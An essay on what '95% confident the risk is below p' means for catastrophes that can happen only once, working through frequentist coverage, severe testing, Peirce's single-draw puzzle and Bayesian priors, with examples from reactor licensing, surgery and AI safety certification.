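# What a confidence level means when the catastrophe can happen only once

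## What "95% confident that the risk is below p" says

Engineers and regulators who assess the risk of a rare disaster often report their result in a form like "we are 95% confident that the probability of catastrophe is below 0.001 per deployment." The 0.001 is an upper limit on the probability that one deployment of a system, such as a reactor, a rocket or a piece of software, ends in catastrophe. The 95% is a confidence level, a measure of the support for the statement that the true risk is below 0.001. Confidence levels are commonly used in work that repeats, such as drug trials and factory inspection. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about what a confidence level means when the catastrophe would be final and nobody could make the decision again.

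Claims of this kind appear in reactor licensing. STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, quotes a national rule that a reactor's emergency shutdown must fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence", a phrase that gives no confidence level. In the United States, a study for the nuclear regulator, the NRC, developed statistical tests to estimate how often a digital control system at an Idaho test reactor would fail on demand. Physicists have published bounds on the probability that a particle collider could set off a disaster on the scale of the Earth. More recently, researchers have proposed similar bounds for AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would let a guarantee take the form of a sound upper bound on the probability that a system violates its safety specification. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want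 regulators to certify AI systems using bounds computed from samples.

The same evidence can support a higher bound on the risk with more confidence, and this mattered in the British licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts the case. The plant's main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. Reviewers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the system on the weaker figure. Extensive testing supported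 that figure at a high confidence level only after licensing.

### A clean record of 2,995 runs

Suppose a developer can simulate one deployment of a system from start to finish. The developer simulates 2,995 randomly drawn deployments and sees no catastrophe. The true risk per run, p, is unknown.

The chance that a single run passes without catastrophe is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all do so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or $(1-p)^n$. A dangerous system will rarely produce a long clean record and a safe one often will:

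| True risk per run | Chance of 2,995 runs without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 0.002 | 0.25% |
| 0.001 | 5.0% |
| 0.0005 | 22% |
| 0.0001 | 74% |

The number 2,995 comes from fixing the middle row in advance. The developer wants a test that a system with a risk of 0.001 would pass only 5% of the time, and so solves

$$(1-0.001)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2$$

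which rounds up to 2,995 runs. For any risk above 0.001 the chance of passing is smaller still. The developer can now argue that if p were 0.001 or more, a record this clean would turn up at most one time in 20, and on the standard statistical reading this is all that "95% confident that p is below 0.001" amounts to. The lower rows of the table show the price. A system with half the permitted risk would still fail the test more than three times in four, so a failed test is weak evidence that the system breaches the limit.

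The calculation also works in reverse, starting from a clean record of n runs and solving for the risk at which that record would have had exactly a 5% chance. The solution, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, is the 95% upper confidence bound. It is computed from the data by a rule whose values fall below the true p in at most 5% of uses. The record does not determine the confidence level, so whoever reports a bound has to choose one. The same 2,995 runs give 50% confidence that p is below 0.00023, 90% confidence that it is below 0.00077 and 99% confidence that it is below 0.0015.

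The 95% bound after n clean runs is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), taking it from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works well even for small samples, giving 15% at n = 20, where the exact bound is 14%. Surgeons had published series of keyhole operations in which no patient lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. When Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to those series, the upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

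Under this rule, demonstrating the Finnish shutdown requirement at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test demands without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. If each mile counts as a run, the rule gives a 95% bound of three in a million, and the confidence in a bound of one in a million is 63%. "Probably" is fair, but 95% confidence in that bound would take about three million safe miles.

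### What the arithmetic assumes

Multiplying 1 − p by itself is valid only if the runs are independent. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, describe the opposite extreme, in which a single hidden variable fixes the outcome of every attempt in a series. If the simulator worked like that, for example because one shared setting determined the outcome of every run, 2,995 clean runs would provide no more evidence than one, which gives 95% confidence only that p is below 0.95.

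The simulator must also draw deployments with the frequencies that real ones will have. Those frequencies can change even if the testing was done correctly. In the self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, so the miles already recorded would no longer represent future driving.

The developer also has to recognise every catastrophe in the simulated runs. Software testers call this having a perfect "oracle". If the checking procedure catches only half of all catastrophes, the clean record limits the rate of *noticed* catastrophes to 0.001, and the bound on p doubles to 0.002.

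The 95% also requires that the developer settled the testing rule beforehand and would have reported any failures. A developer who restarts the count after each catastrophe, without changing the system, will eventually get 2,995 clean runs in a row for any p below 1. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address a related problem, in which testers check their bound as results come in and stop once it is low enough. They construct a bound that stays valid under such checking.

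The 95% is calculated as if all these conditions were certain. Bishop and colleagues state that a real assessor would not be certain of the assumptions, and that this doubt should lower his confidence in the claim. They say that working out by how much is difficult and probably a matter for expert judgement.

### Randomness and ignorance

Before a bent coin is tossed, nobody can tell which way it will land. The outcome is random, and a probability of heads, perhaps 0.3, describes that randomness. The bend does not change from toss to toss, so an observer who cannot say whether the probability is 0.3 or 0.4 is ignorant of a fixed fact. More tosses reduce this ignorance but not the randomness. Engineers call the randomness aleatory uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty. In the 2,995-run example, p corresponds to the bend, and the 95% concerns our ignorance of p.

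The division is less clear for software. According to Bishop and colleagues, the idea that a program can have a failure probability is now widely accepted, because it is uncertain which circumstances cause failure and when they will come up in use. They recall that some experts once denied this, since a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. A simulated deployment can be similar. Its starting conditions may fully determine the run, and p then depends on how often the bad conditions occur.

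Philosophers call a probability a *chance* if it is a fact about the physical situation, whatever anyone believes. The coin's 0.3 seems to be one. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. Two people can have different credences that p is below 0.001 without either having made an error. *Coverage* is the share of a method's uses in which it gives a true statement, if its assumptions hold. Giving an event a frequency also requires a *reference class*, the set of cases among which to count it. A patient about to have her appendix out belongs to the class of all patients who have that operation, the class of her surgeon's patients, and the class of people her age, and the frequency of injury may differ in each.

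The derivation of 2,995 establishes coverage. Its 5% is the chance of a clean record if the risk is 0.001, which is easily confused with the chance that the risk is 0.001 or more given a clean record. Bishop and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system survives 4,602 test demands and its makers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. They then explain in brackets that the probability of a worse failure rate is only 0.01, which is a statement of credence.

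The count of 4,602 fits the gloss. Coverage of 99% takes 4,603 failure-free demands, but 4,602 is right for someone who began by spreading credence evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1 and then updated on the record. The difference of one demand doesn't matter in practice, and *First time seeing a rare event*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, calls the 3/n rule robust because both ways of reasoning lead to it. But the agreement depends on the even starting point, which gives 50% credence to the system failing on more than half its demands, and hardly anyone would start there with a reactor.

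In ordinary speech, "confident" can have yet another meaning. Rougier (2019), in *Confidence in risk assessments*, discusses a film scene in which a CIA officer puts the probability that Osama Bin Laden is in a certain compound at "a soft sixty". "Soft" might mean that the officer has little evidence, or that sixty per cent is the highest probability he would give. Rougier would have risk managers ask experts a question with a checkable answer, such as their 90% interval for the probability they will give in five years' time. That interval measures how far an expert's opinion might move, which helps a manager who can wait. The 95% in the 2,995-run example does not measure this, though one could well read a demand for "a good confidence" as a request for such a measure.

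### One deployment

The developer computed the bound from 2,995 runs, and the decision concerns a single deployment in the real world.

Suppose the real run goes well. If we count it with the others, the developer now has 2,996 clean runs, and the 95% bound moves from 0.0009997 to 0.0009994. A system with a risk of 0.01 would have had a 99% chance of success, and a system with a risk of 0.0001 a 99.99% chance. The developer therefore learns almost nothing from the success about which of the two is in use, although one is a hundred times as dangerous as the other.

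Now suppose run 2,996 ends in catastrophe. According to *First time seeing a rare event*, a first occurrence on the Nth observation gives a 95% interval from about 0.1/N to 4.7/N, which here is roughly 0.00004 to 0.0016. That interval includes the 0.001 of the original claim, so even the catastrophe would not show the claim to be false. Nobody can use a corrected figure after a final catastrophe, but in most fields people begin to learn at this point. A surgical team would revise its figure and perhaps its technique. Bridge builders had many such chances to learn. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, against fewer than 0.4% per decade once the theory of civil engineering had improved.

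A protection system faces demands for years and an AI system may run millions of times, so the unit of the risk figure matters a great deal. At a risk of 0.001 per run, a plan for 1,000 runs carries a 63% chance of catastrophe. But repeated use does not produce the missing evidence. The series would stop at the first catastrophe, so anyone still deciding whether to continue would have a real-world record of zero catastrophes, whether p was 0.01 or 0.0001.

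## Confidence as the error rate of a method used many times

The usual meaning of "95% confident" comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. His *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) describes how to estimate an unknown number from data that depend on it. The statistician performs a random experiment, computes two limits from the results by a rule fixed beforehand, and states that the unknown number lies between them. The rule must give a true statement with the same high probability, say 99%, whatever the unknown number is. Sometimes only one limit is needed. Neyman mentions a buyer who wants an upper limit on the share of defective goods in a batch, and the upper bound on p in the 2,995-run example is a limit of this sort.

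For Neyman, the 99% is a property of the rule for computing the limits. The limits change from sample to sample, so they have probabilities, but the unknown number is fixed. He compares it to the 1,000th decimal of π, which he did not know but which no random experiment determines. In the same way, the average income of Londoners in 1935 either lay between £100 and £300 or did not. On his theory the probability that it did could only be 0 or 1, and somebody would have to find out the average to learn which. He then imagines that a statistician has drawn a sample and computed limits of 1 and 2. He asks whether the unknown number lies between 1 and 2 with probability 99%, and answers "obviously in the negative".

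Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, shows what goes wrong if the 95% is applied to limits already calculated. Suppose a 95% rule has given the limits 1 and 3 when the true value is 5. Putting these figures into the formula for coverage gives the statement that 5 lies between 1 and 3 with probability 0.95, which he calls absurd. Similarly, if the true risk is 0.002 and the developer's bound is 0.0009997, the formula gives a 95% probability that 0.002 is smaller than 0.0009997.

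Neyman held that the developer may assert the bound, or act as if it were true. He called this "inductive behavior", a habit of action adopted because it rarely leads to error, to distinguish it from reasoning towards a degree of belief. In 1937 he compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance, who knows how often the bank will win whatever the gamblers bet on. Once the roulette ball has stopped, its position does not help the organiser guess where the gamblers put their money.

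In a footnote, Neyman treats rival theories of probability as equally legitimate, like Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, as long as nobody mixes them. He names Harold Jeffreys, the Fellow who communicated the paper to the Royal Society, as someone whose theory does allow a probability for the income of Londoners in 1935.

### A long run of unlike problems

The method can be used on a different problem each time, so nobody has to license the same reactor a thousand times. Neyman had written by 1937 that it was "not necessary that the problem of estimation should be the same" in every case. If a statistician works on a thousand problems, each with its own unknown number and its own kind of data, and computes 99% limits properly each time, about 99% of his statements will be true.

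Forty years later, Neyman was irritated that he still often heard scientists and applied statisticians say that an error rate makes sense only when one tests the same hypothesis many times. He asked the reader to picture the whole of "human experience" as one long series of tests, in astronomy, road traffic, radiation biology and weather modification. Even if the researchers choose different error probabilities, the share of errors in the series will be close to the average of those probabilities.

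The best answer Neyman's theory has for one-off decisions is to count each one among the many decisions made with the same method. A regulator may review 200 systems in a career, including reactors, rockets and driverless cars, each only once. If every bound has a 5% chance of being false, the regulator can expect about ten false bounds, and the number will be between 4 and 16 in more than nine careers out of ten. The error rate varies much more between short careers. A regulator who reviews only 20 systems has a 36% chance of reporting no false bounds and a 26% chance of reporting two or more.

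The 1937 wording requires the statistician to be certain of the form of the probability law behind the data, and the experiments to be independent. If all 200 developers use the same flawed simulator, many of their bounds may be false at once. Neyman also knew how easily a random draw goes wrong in practice. He describes Whitetop, a five-year cloud-seeding experiment in the United States whose published description called it "properly randomized in the statistical sense". It rained less on days with seeding than on other days, but the difference also appeared in places 90 to 180 miles away, some of them partly upwind, and in the hours before seeding began. Seeding could not have caused that, so Neyman concluded that the randomisation had failed, and wondered whether crews had stayed on the ground when storms were coming. He wanted the institutions that pay for experiments to audit the randomisation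 as they audit the accounts. A regulator who receives 2,995 clean runs from a developer has the same reason to check how the developer drew them.

There is a deeper difficulty in that the long run counts every false bound alike. Suppose 199 of the regulator's cases are minor and the last is a machine that could kill millions. The regulator uses a 5% error probability for the minor cases and 0.1% for the machine. Neyman would approve, since he thought that the more important error deserved the lower probability. But the average over the series is then 4.98%, and it would have been 5% if the regulator had taken no special care at all. The career-long error rate says almost nothing about the machine. What protects the public there is the 0.1% for that one test, and a long run of other problems does not explain what a probability of 0.1% means for a single test. (Which cases should belong to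 the series at all is a further question.)

### What a clean record rules out

One can also look at what the test would probably have shown if the system were dangerous. This requires deciding which mistake the test should mainly prevent. In Neyman's example of a food additive that might cause cancer, the manufacturer may worry more about a false verdict that the additive causes cancer, while a consumer will worry more about a false verdict that it does not. In the 2,995-run example, the public is in the consumer's position, so the worse mistake is to declare that p is below 0.001 when it is not.

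The 5% chance of that mistake applies to a system exactly at the limit, and more dangerous systems pass far less often. A developer would need about 400 attempts, on average, to get one clean record with a system at twice the permitted risk, and about 12 trillion with a system at ten times the permitted risk. The test is therefore much better at stopping very dangerous systems than "95%" suggests. But a developer could plausibly make 400 attempts if simulated runs are cheap and it need not report the failures.

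The power of a test is the probability of avoiding the less important mistake. Neyman complained that textbooks neglected it and that researchers therefore ran experiments not worth performing, such as one with an error probability of 1% and only a 2% chance of detecting the effect of interest. Here the less important mistake is to fail a safe system, and a system with a tenth of the permitted risk fails about a quarter of the time. Neyman's remedies include more observations and a change of design. If the regulator asks for 4,742 runs and allows one catastrophe among them, a system at the limit still passes 5% of the time. But a system with a risk of 0.0001 now passes 92% of the time instead of 74%, and a system with a risk of 0.002 passes 0.08% of the time instead of 0.25%. This test has better error rates, although the public might find it hard to accept a licence for a system that has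 already caused a simulated disaster.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses probabilities of this kind to interpret a single result. On her account of severe testing, data support a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a test which it would probably have failed if it were false. The same 2,995 clean runs test different claims with different severity:

| Claim | Chance of at least one catastrophe in 2,995 runs if p were exactly at the stated limit |
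|---|---|
| p is below 0.002 | 99.75% |
| p is below 0.001 | 95% |
| p is below 0.0005 | 78% |
| p is below 0.0001 | 26% |

The clean record is good evidence that p is below 0.002 and hardly any evidence that it is below 0.0001. This reading concerns what would probably have happened in this test of this system, so it doesn't need a series of other systems. That is an advantage over a career-long error rate when the decision is unique. The reading still doesn't give the probability that p is below 0.001. An engineer with strong independent reasons to think p is 0.002 could look at the clean record and conclude that a 1-in-400 event had occurred.

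### One draw with everything at stake

In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked why a long-run frequency should matter to somebody who will choose only once. He imagined a man who must draw a single card from one of two packs. One pack holds 25 red cards and a black one, and the other holds 25 black cards and a red one. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black card eternal misery. Nobody doubts that he should choose the mostly red pack. But Peirce took probability to concern how often a kind of inference succeeds in the long run, and this man will draw only once. If he draws the black card from the mostly red pack, it will not comfort him that most such draws are red.

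Peirce concluded that the man's own interests cannot make his choice reasonable. He has to identify his interests with those of an unlimited community, whose members will go on making such choices when he no longer can. On this view, people cannot be logical if they are selfish. Peirce thought the problem applied to ordinary risks as well as to strange bets about eternity, because everyone dies after a finite number of risks, too few to guarantee that their results will match the probabilities.

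For a reactor or a rocket, a method's low error rate over many uses is a fairly good reason to rely on it in a single case. The regulator acts for a public that will live with many such decisions, made by many regulators, and can reasonably want a policy that seldom goes wrong. This reason is less convincing when the catastrophe would destroy the community itself. Peirce wanted the community to extend beyond every limit of time and did not restrict it to human beings, so one could still appeal to minds elsewhere. But few people who worry about human extinction would be reassured to know that other civilisations following the same policy will mostly survive.

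The answer also seems to get the man's reason wrong. Even if he cares about nobody else, he should still choose the mostly red pack, and for the same reason, that he is more likely to draw a red card from it. Peirce has explained why a community would want its members to choose this way, but not why "more likely" should matter to the man himself, which was the puzzle.

A final catastrophe creates a related problem for Neyman, since it ends the series over which he counts errors. A defender can reply by counting errors over all the ways a regulator's career might go, weighted by their probabilities. In some of these histories the first licence leads to the end of everything, and in others the regulator retires after 200 reviews. When the bounds reported in all the histories are pooled, on average at most 5% of them are false, even though some histories stop early. This is because earlier events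 determine whether another test takes place, but if it does, its bound still has at most a 5% chance of being false.

The reply is mathematically correct, and it shows that coverage does not require the series to continue. But the 5% no longer describes a frequency that anyone could observe. *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* bases its whole recommendation on what Neyman calls an empirical law, confirmed by numerous experiments, that frequencies in long series of trials approach the calculated probabilities. Nobody can do such experiments on a set of possible histories, because only one of them will happen. Some frequentists would not have wanted to apply the theory to single events anyway. Neyman quotes Richard von Mises, who said that his theory of probability had nothing whatever to do with how probable it was that Germany would go to war with Liberia again.

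A bound can also be false without a catastrophe happening. If a system with a risk of 0.002 passes a test meant to show that its risk is below 0.001, the bound is false, but a single deployment will still go well 998 times out of 1,000, and the regulator will probably never discover the mistake. Suppose a regulator licenses 1,000 systems for one deployment each. Fifty have a risk of 0.002, so their bounds are false, and 950 have a risk just under 0.001, so their bounds are true. The 50 mistakes contribute 0.1 expected catastrophes and the 950 correct decisions contribute about 0.95, so most of the expected harm would remain even if the regulator made no mistakes.

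### When the data give the interval away

A method's error rate can also be a bad guide to one of its results when the data show that the result is unusual. Morey and colleagues illustrated this with a lost submarine in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (2016), and Scott Lee retells the example in order to answer it in *Confidence as Forecast* (2026). A rescue ship has to lower a line to a hatch halfway along a 10-metre submarine on the sea floor. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and the rescuers report the stretch between them as the interval for the hatch. This is a valid 50% confidence interval because the bubbles come from opposite halves of the hull, with the hatch between them, half the time.

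But the rescuers can see how far apart the bubbles are. If the gap is more than 5 metres, the bubbles cannot both have come from the same half, and the hatch must be between them. If the gap is 10 centimetres, it almost certainly is not. For a gap of d metres, with d no more than 5, the midpoint of the two bubbles is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch 10 − d metres long, centred on the hatch. The interval contains the hatch when the midpoint falls in the central d metres of that stretch. The share of such intervals that contain the hatch is therefore d/(10 − d):

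| Gap between the bubbles | Share of such intervals that contain the hatch |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1% |
| 1 m | 11% |
| 2.5 m | 33% |
| 4 m | 67% |
| 5 m or more | 100% |

If a rescue crew can see a gap of 10 centimetres, it would be foolish to tell them that the method is right half the time. Lee also mentions an even sillier procedure, which ignores the data. It returns the entire number line with probability 95% and an empty interval otherwise. Its coverage is 95%, but anyone who receives the empty interval knows that it is wrong.

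Neyman had a partial defence, because he never thought coverage was enough. Many rules share the same coverage, and he wanted the statistician to look for one that gives short intervals, or tight bounds where only one limit matters. The procedure with the empty interval would lose any such comparison. The submarine example is harder to answer. A better 50% rule leaves out positions that the length of the hull makes impossible. When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the hatch must be within half a metre of their midpoint, so this rule gives a one-metre interval instead of the full nine metres. Both intervals are certain to contain the hatch, but the stated confidence level of the shorter one is still 50%.

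This could not happen with the developer's bound from the runs alone, because the rule uses only the number of catastrophes, and one record of 2,995 clean runs looks like any other. But outside information could have the same effect. Suppose that after the test an engineer finds a fault that will cause a catastrophe in one deployment out of 500 but by chance did not show up in the simulated runs. The bound still comes from a method with 95% coverage, but the engineer knows it is false.

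### Can a computed bound keep its 95%?

Lee agrees that the rescuers should take the gap into account, but he thinks frequentists can still talk about single intervals. He treats "this interval contains the true value" as an event to forecast. The forecaster gives a probability, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it does not. The average penalty is 0.5 for always stating that the submarine interval contains the hatch, 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, and about 0.12 in Lee's simulations for a forecast based on the interval's width. He recommends using a feature such as width if its relation to coverage is the same whatever the true value is, and using the confidence level if no such feature exists.

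In a companion paper, *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, Lee (2026) criticizes the slogan that an interval either contains the true value or does not. He describes a physician whose patient tests positive for flu. The test detects 75% of cases and correctly clears 98% of people without flu, and 10% of patients like her have it, so she has an 81% probability of having flu. The patient already has flu or doesn't, but it would be absurd for the physician to refuse to use the 81% for that reason. On this argument, a regulator could also say that a bound already computed is true with probability 95%.

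The physician, however, knows how common flu is. If only one patient in 1,000 had it, the same positive result would give a probability of under 4%. The 2,995 runs provide no figure equivalent to the 10% prevalence of flu. Imagine that 1,000 systems come up for testing, of which 900 have a risk of exactly 0.001 and 100 have a risk of 0.0001. About 45 of the riskier systems and 74 of the safer ones will pass. The regulator will have said "p is below 0.001" falsely in 45 cases out of 1,000, which is within the promised 5%. But 38% of the 119 systems that passed do not meet the limit, so a regulator who sees a clean record would be badly mistaken to take 95% as the probability that the system meets it.

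Lee also describes a shell game in which three cups hide ranges of dollars, and only one range contains the prize. The player picks a cup, the performer removes a losing cup that the player did not pick, and the player may switch. Switching wins two times out of three. Lee argues that someone who will say only that the first cup "either wins or doesn't" has no basis for switching. This seems unfair to Neyman, whose theory is about choosing habits of action by their long-run success. "Always switch" is such a habit, and the player can adopt it without assigning a probability to any particular cup.

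The argument from forecasting is better, but it does not fit the developer's bound. Lee's result assumes that coverage is exactly 95% whatever the unknown number is. Neyman had warned that exact coverage is sometimes impossible when the data are counts, and that one may have to settle for "at least" 95%. With 2,995 runs, the lowest bound the rule can give is 0.0009997, which is the bound for a clean record. For every system with a lower risk than that, the bound is true 100% of the time. For a system with a risk of 0.0015, it is true about 99% of the time. A forecaster would therefore need to know the system's risk, p, to choose the probability with the smallest average penalty.

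The 95% is even harder to apply to the bound once we know that the record is clean. Lee argues that merely knowing an interval's limits cannot force the probability to 0 or 1. He points out that if the number of possible results is finite, any interval already seen will turn up again in later uses of the method, and the model gives those uses 95% coverage too. But the 95% applies to a later use before anyone has seen its result. If somebody repeated the whole series of 2,995 runs a million times with a system whose risk is 0.002, about 2,500 of the series would be clean, and all of them would give the same false bound.

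Lee concedes that when no suitable feature of the data exists, a forecast that varies with the data requires something extra, such as a prior distribution for the unknown number, and that Neyman's theory does not supply one. He is right that 95% can be a sensible forecast for somebody who knows only that a method with that coverage produced the bound. An official with 100 unopened reports, each containing such a bound, can expect about five of the bounds to be false. If she opens one and finds 2,995 clean runs, the probability that its bound is true depends on how common safe systems were among those that developers submitted.

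## Confidence as a degree of belief about one event

If nobody knows how common safe systems were before testing, Bayesian statisticians let the official with the 100 reports use her own credence instead. She starts with a *prior*, which spreads her credence over the possible values of p. She multiplies her credence in each value by the chance of a clean record if p had that value, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives her *posterior*. When she says she is "95% confident that p is below 0.001", she means that 95% of her posterior credence lies below 0.001.

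A confidence level stated as a degree of belief is about this system alone. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) argues that coverage, by contrast, gives no reason to believe the result in a single case.

### What a degree of belief is

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), measured a belief by what a person would do because of it. In one of his examples, a traveller has taken the road he thinks is probably right and sees somebody across the fields whom he could ask. The less sure he is, the farther he will walk to ask. Suppose the wrong road would add an hour to his journey and he would spend at most six minutes finding out whether he is on it. His credence that he is on the wrong road is then 10%. That figure has a clear meaning even though he makes the journey only once.

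Ramsey also argued that credences should obey the rules of probability, because anyone whose credences break them can be made to lose money for certain. An engineer with 95% credence that a pump will pass its next test and 10% credence that it will fail would pay 95p for a ticket worth £1 if it passes, and 10p for one worth £1 if it fails. The two tickets cost her £1.05 and return £1 whatever happens. The statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the same argument independently. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage replaced bets with choices between actions in general. He proved that a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and preferred the action with the highest average utility.

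On this view, a confidence level is meaningful even when the event can happen only once. Appleby, in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, gives the example of Alice, who buys one of a million lottery tickets and wins. She still could not reasonably have expected to win, and this is a claim about one draw. Appleby adds that frequentists rely on single-case probabilities without admitting it. They assume that a coin's probability of heads stays the same from toss to toss, which makes no sense unless each toss has a probability. The calculation behind the 2,995 runs relies on the same assumption, since it multiplies together one factor of 1 − p for each run.

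It is less obvious what p could be for someone who recognises only degrees of belief. De Finetti proved that if a person's credence in any record of runs, however long, depends on the number of catastrophes in it and not on their order, then her credences are exactly those of someone who believes in a fixed but unknown p and spreads credence over its possible values. She can therefore use p in calculations without believing that it exists.

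### The probability of a frequency

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick brought this way of thinking to reactor safety in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They used "frequency" for the result of a repeated experiment, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. In their "probability of frequency" format, an analyst asks how often a catastrophe would occur if the same plant ran many times, then reports a curve showing her credence in each possible answer. In the 2,995-run example, "95% confident that p is below 0.001" is one point on such a curve.

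Kaplan and Garrick explained what a number like 95% means without referring to bets, using an imagined basket of 1,000 well-mixed, numbered coupons. A probability of 0.95 is the confidence a person has, before a blind draw, that the coupon's number will be 950 or lower.

George Apostolakis defended the approach in *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* (1990). Serious accidents at nuclear plants and waste repositories are so rare that analysts need expert opinion, and Bayesian updating gives them a rule for combining that opinion with tests and operating records. Frequentist methods have no comparable rule for an expert's opinion about one plant.

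### One occasion needs only the mean

If the risk is p, the chance of catastrophe on the next occasion is also p. Somebody who doesn't know p has to average over the values it might have, weighted by her credence f(p) in each:

$$P(\text{catastrophe next time}) = \int_0^1 p\, f(p)\, dp$$

This average is the mean of her distribution, and it is her predictive probability. The spread around the mean drops out. Consider three engineers who have the same mean and little else in common:

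| Belief about p | Catastrophe in one deployment | At least one catastrophe in 1,000 deployments | Predictive probability after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% | 0.1% |
| Equally likely to be 0 or 0.002 | 0.1% | 43% | 0.0999% |
| 1 with credence 0.001, otherwise 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |

If the system will run only once and nobody can study it further, the three engineers have no reason to disagree. They disagree about a long programme of runs and about how much they could learn from a trial.

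Even when "95% confident" expresses a credence, it leaves a wide range of possible values for the probability of catastrophe in a single deployment. Suppose we know only that 95% of somebody's credence about that probability lies below 0.001. If that 95% is all at zero and the other 5% is at 0.001, her predictive probability is 0.00005. If the 95% is just under 0.001 and the other 5% is at 1, her predictive probability is about 0.051, roughly 1,000 times higher.

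### Three priors and the same clean record

The developer's figure for the next run depends on the prior, and statisticians have proposed several for people who know little. Pierre-Simon Laplace spread credence evenly over values of p from 0 to 1. After n clean runs, this uniform prior gives a predictive probability of 1/(n + 2), a case of what later writers called the rule of succession. For 2,995 runs, that is 1/2,997, or 0.00033. Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more credence near 0 and 1. His prior leads to the same conclusions whether one works with p or a transformation of it, such as its square root. For the same 2,995 runs, it gives 0.5/2,996, or 0.00017.

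A third person might put half her credence on the catastrophe being impossible and spread the other half evenly over all values of p. If a catastrophe is impossible, a clean record is certain. If it is possible, the average chance of 2,995 clean runs is 1/2,996. After seeing the clean record, her credence that a catastrophe is possible falls from 1/2 to 1/2,997. If one is possible, the probability of it happening on the next run is also 1/2,997. Her overall probability of a catastrophe on the next run is the product of the two, about 1 in 9 million.

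| Prior | Credence that p is below 0.001 | Probability of catastrophe in the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95.0% | 0.00033 |
| Jeffreys | 98.6% | 0.00017 |
| Half on "impossible", half uniform | 99.998% | 0.00000011 |

All three people can say they are at least 95% confident that p is below 0.001, but their answers about the next run differ by a factor of up to 3,000.

More clean runs increase the ratio between the first and third answers, because the first falls as 1/(n + 2) and the third as the square of that. The first answer is about 100 times the third after 100 clean runs, and about a million times the third after a million. The choice of prior therefore stays important, although statisticians often hope that more data will make it unimportant. A catastrophe in run 2,996 would end the disagreement by ruling out "impossible", and both people would then give 2/2,998, or 0.00067,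 if they survived.

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, explain why evidence can fail in this way. If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the evidence cannot change their relative odds. The clean record is certain if the catastrophe is impossible and 99.97% likely if the risk is one in ten million, so it barely distinguishes the two hypotheses. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which people observe swans only in Raleigh. However many white swans they see, they learn nothing about whether all swans are white or all swans outside Raleigh are black. Popper thought this result "shattering" for the idea that probabilities can justify learning from experience. I don't think it counts much against Bayes's rule, since no other method could use these observations to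 tell the hypotheses apart either. But it means that a figure like 1 in 9 million comes mainly from the prior.

A prior can contain real knowledge. In another of Appleby's examples, Alice spins a roulette wheel once and gets 11. From this alone, she can infer almost nothing about whether the wheel is fair. But if she knows that every wheel on the market is either fair or a trick wheel that always stops at 10, the single spin proves that hers is fair. Similarly, everybody who knows that the system comes from the earlier batch of 900 riskier and 100 safer ones should give a predictive probability of 0.00044 after a clean record, and frequentists would agree. Nobody has such a list of possibilities for a new kind of machine. Assigning half one's credence to the catastrophe being impossible might be sensible if a physical interlock rules it out, but reckless if the developer merely hopes it is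 impossible. Some assessors avoid choosing how much credence to assign by looking for the worst prior that fits the agreed facts.

### A bet that nobody can collect

Ramsey and de Finetti explained credences through bets, but a bet on a final catastrophe can't reveal a person's credence. Suppose a regulator offers a developer a ticket that pays £1 if the deployment kills everyone. The developer won't buy it, however likely he thinks that is, because he could never collect. A ticket that pays £1 if there is no catastrophe won't reveal his credence either. If he buys it for 99p, he either gains a penny or dies and loses money he could not have spent. He should therefore buy it whether his credence in catastrophe is one in a million or one half.

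Savage's theory has the same weakness, because it assumes that a prize is worth the same whichever event brings it. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann gave the example of a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man would rather win money if she survives than if she dies, so his choice of bets does not reveal how likely he thinks she is to survive.

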